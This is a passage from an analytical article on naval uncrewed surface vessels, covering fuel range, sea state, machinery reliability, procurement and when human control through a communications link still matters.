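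Bases are a large part of the problem. Caudle said the Navy's access to them was shrinking, and told sailors in September that it would not soon return to Bahrain, where Iranian attacks had made the facilities unusable. Ships can move out of danger, but Caudle added that this makes it harder to find a place to launch uncrewed craft. Altman describes a possible solution tried at RIMPAC, where the amphibious ship USS Essex launched and recovered a USV.

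The distance to fuel can matter more than the link. Suppose a boat has a range of 1,000 nautical miles, like a Corsair, and keeps moving at a steady speed. If it refuels 200 miles from its patrol area, the round trip uses 400 miles of that range, and the boat spends 60% of its time on patrol. If it refuels 400 miles away, it spends only 20%. Moving the fuel closer would triple the time on patrol, whereas the best improvement in the earlier table raises success by about 2%.

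This is an unfavourable case, because a boat that mostly drifts uses far less fuel. Saronic concluded from a January test that a Corsair could loiter for more than 50 days, but a boat that has to follow ships or search an area cannot drift.

Refuelling at sea would help. On 11 August 2026, a support ship off Virginia towed a robotic connector that captured, refuelled and released a small USV dozens of times in one day. The system completed about 100 connections over several days and transferred 400 gallons during the main event, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Demonstrates USV Refueling At Sea Using Robotic Towed Connector* (2026). The system still needs a crewed ship to tow the connector, and the article does not report how rough the sea was.

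Waves are a separate limit. "We're finding out sea state has a lot of detrimental effects," Caudle said, adding that the boats have to be the right size. The Corsair has reportedly worked in sea state 5, when waves reach about four metres, and Saronic said its January test included conditions that no human operator aboard could have endured. But a boat that stays afloat in such seas may still be unable to hold a camera steady or come alongside a swimmer, however good its software is.

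### Machinery that wears out

Burgess (2021) reported in *Rigorous Systems Engineering Vital for Ensuring USV Reliability, Admiral Says* that Congress was worried about the reliability of USV machinery and that Rear Admiral Casey Moton had promised extensive testing on land. Even machinery that fails once every 720 hours on average has a 37% chance of completing a thirty-day patrol without a failure.

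Such problems can last for years, as they have with the Navy's minesweeping system, a USV that tows equipment to set off mines and works from a littoral combat ship, a small warship for coastal waters. In 2022 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, found the system not operationally suitable, a judgement that covers matters such as reliability and maintenance. DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* for fiscal year 2025 found that it "remains not operationally suitable".

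In June 2025, the Navy nevertheless certified that these ships and their mine equipment could replace its old minesweepers in the Middle East. It ran no operational tests of the full mine package that year, and the test office still lacked the data to judge whether the package worked. The Navy was also working to improve the system's communications range and endurance, so the link was one of several weaknesses.

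Sam Howard, a former minesweeper captain, described the same mixture of problems to Military Times (2026), saying that the new systems "don't have the endurance" and that their automation was less effective than crewed systems had been. The mother ship also has to stay within line of sight of its USV, which limits how far away it can work. A satellite link might remove that limit, but it would not fix a broken winch or refuel the vessel.

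### Numbers and procurement

A navy can compensate for unreliable boats by sending more of them. Inside Unmanned Systems estimates that each Corsair at Bandar Abbas cost $1 million to $1.2 million, about as much as four Ukrainian boats. If each cheaper boat has a 40% chance of reaching the target, independent of the others, the chance that at least one of four gets through is 87%, slightly better than one expensive boat with an 80% chance.

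The advantage disappears if the cheap boats share a weakness. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a jammer that stops every remotely controlled boat. The chance that at least one of the four gets through falls to 61%, while an expensive boat that can finish the trip without a link still has an 80% chance. Whether several cheap boats are better than one autonomous boat therefore depends partly on how well the enemy can attack the link.

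Having more boats on patrol also helps in peacetime or on a rescue, because the nearest one is likely to be closer. CENTCOM's spokesman gave proximity as one reason for choosing the Corsair in June. Saronic had built 300 Corsairs by May 2026, according to Inside Unmanned Systems.

The Navy's buying habits help explain why it did not have such fleets sooner. In 2025 GAO found that changes of leadership had delayed reform, and that uncrewed systems competed for money with ships, submarines and aircraft carriers. The Navy had also fixed the requirements for its large USV and extra-large UUV early, which made them harder to adapt later. It has since moved about 200 projects from 25 offices under one acquisition executive, Rebecca Gassler, according to *GAO*, The Maritime Executive's article on the audit.

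Poor procurement mostly explains why boats are missing or out of date. It can also contribute to a wrong turn by a boat that has arrived, for example when rival companies' systems fail to communicate, but it cannot explain the error by itself. Distance, fuel and maintenance probably limit the results of an American patrol in the Pacific more than the control link does. The link and the pilot probably matter more in a remotely steered attack on a defended harbour close to home.

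### The case for more autonomy

Better software should make links and operators less important. In the model, as the software improves and a approaches 1, operators have fewer errors to correct and more correct actions that they could wrongly override. A boat that can finish its job without communicating is also harder to find and jam, and it does not need a satellite company's permission to operate.

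The Navy is heading in this direction. Reuters described its aim as a fleet that can move in swarms and "without human command". Even refuelling may no longer need an operator. Amitai Peleg, whose company Sealartec built the towed connector, wants USVs to guide themselves into position, "virtually eliminating human dependency from the loop".

The argument is strong for routine navigation. A computer can monitor radar for thirty days without the lapses that boredom causes in people, and the Pacific deployment suggests that it already handles most encounters properly. If that share reaches 99%, a supervisor who keeps taking control will probably do harm. Giving operators more takeover practice without teaching them when to leave the vessel alone could make things worse.

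### What still needs a person

The case is weaker for decisions that a navy reserves for people. Moton said in 2021 that a human in the loop would always fire the weapons. That commitment was stricter than Directive 3000.09, which allows some weapons to select their own targets after a special review. The Navy could abandon the commitment, but while it holds, better software cannot replace the link for firing weapons.

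Even when the software is excellent, the link can remain important if a few decisions are reserved for people. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 events need a person's decision, and the software handles 99% of the other 980 correctly, making about ten errors. If the link is up 95% of the time and the operator decides correctly 95% of the time, about 18 of the 20 go well. Without the link, none do. Losing it would therefore cause about 18 more failures, almost twice the number of software errors, though in many of those cases the vessel might only have held its fire and missed an opportunity.

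The operator can make some of these decisions in advance. Before the attack on Bandar Abbas, a commander could have chosen the dock as the target and sent the boats in under radio silence. This works for a fixed military target when little is likely to change, but it works badly against a moving ship in a crowded strait, where a ferry may cross in front of the ship or the ship's crew may surrender.

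It is harder to measure how well a system will handle unforeseen events, because test averages cover only the situations that engineers thought to test. In the Apache rescue, for example, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called the boat's role a "surprise", since such boats were there for surveillance and were not necessarily equipped for search and rescue. Without a new order, software written to watch shipping would presumably have continued to do so. Someone had to see that the boat could do a different job, and a link had to carry the order.

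Even if software learns to recognise people in the water and offer to help them, a commander may still have to choose between sending a boat to a downed pilot and keeping it near a suspected minelayer. That choice depends on what the rest of the force is doing, and the boat can get that information only through a link.

A navy could support these decisions without a joystick or a constant video feed. It could let the software handle routine collision avoidance, allow the supervisor to stop the vessel or change its task, and reserve direct steering for jobs such as picking up a swimmer. The supervisor would then have fewer chances to spoil a correct manoeuvre, and short orders can often still get through when the link is too poor for steering.
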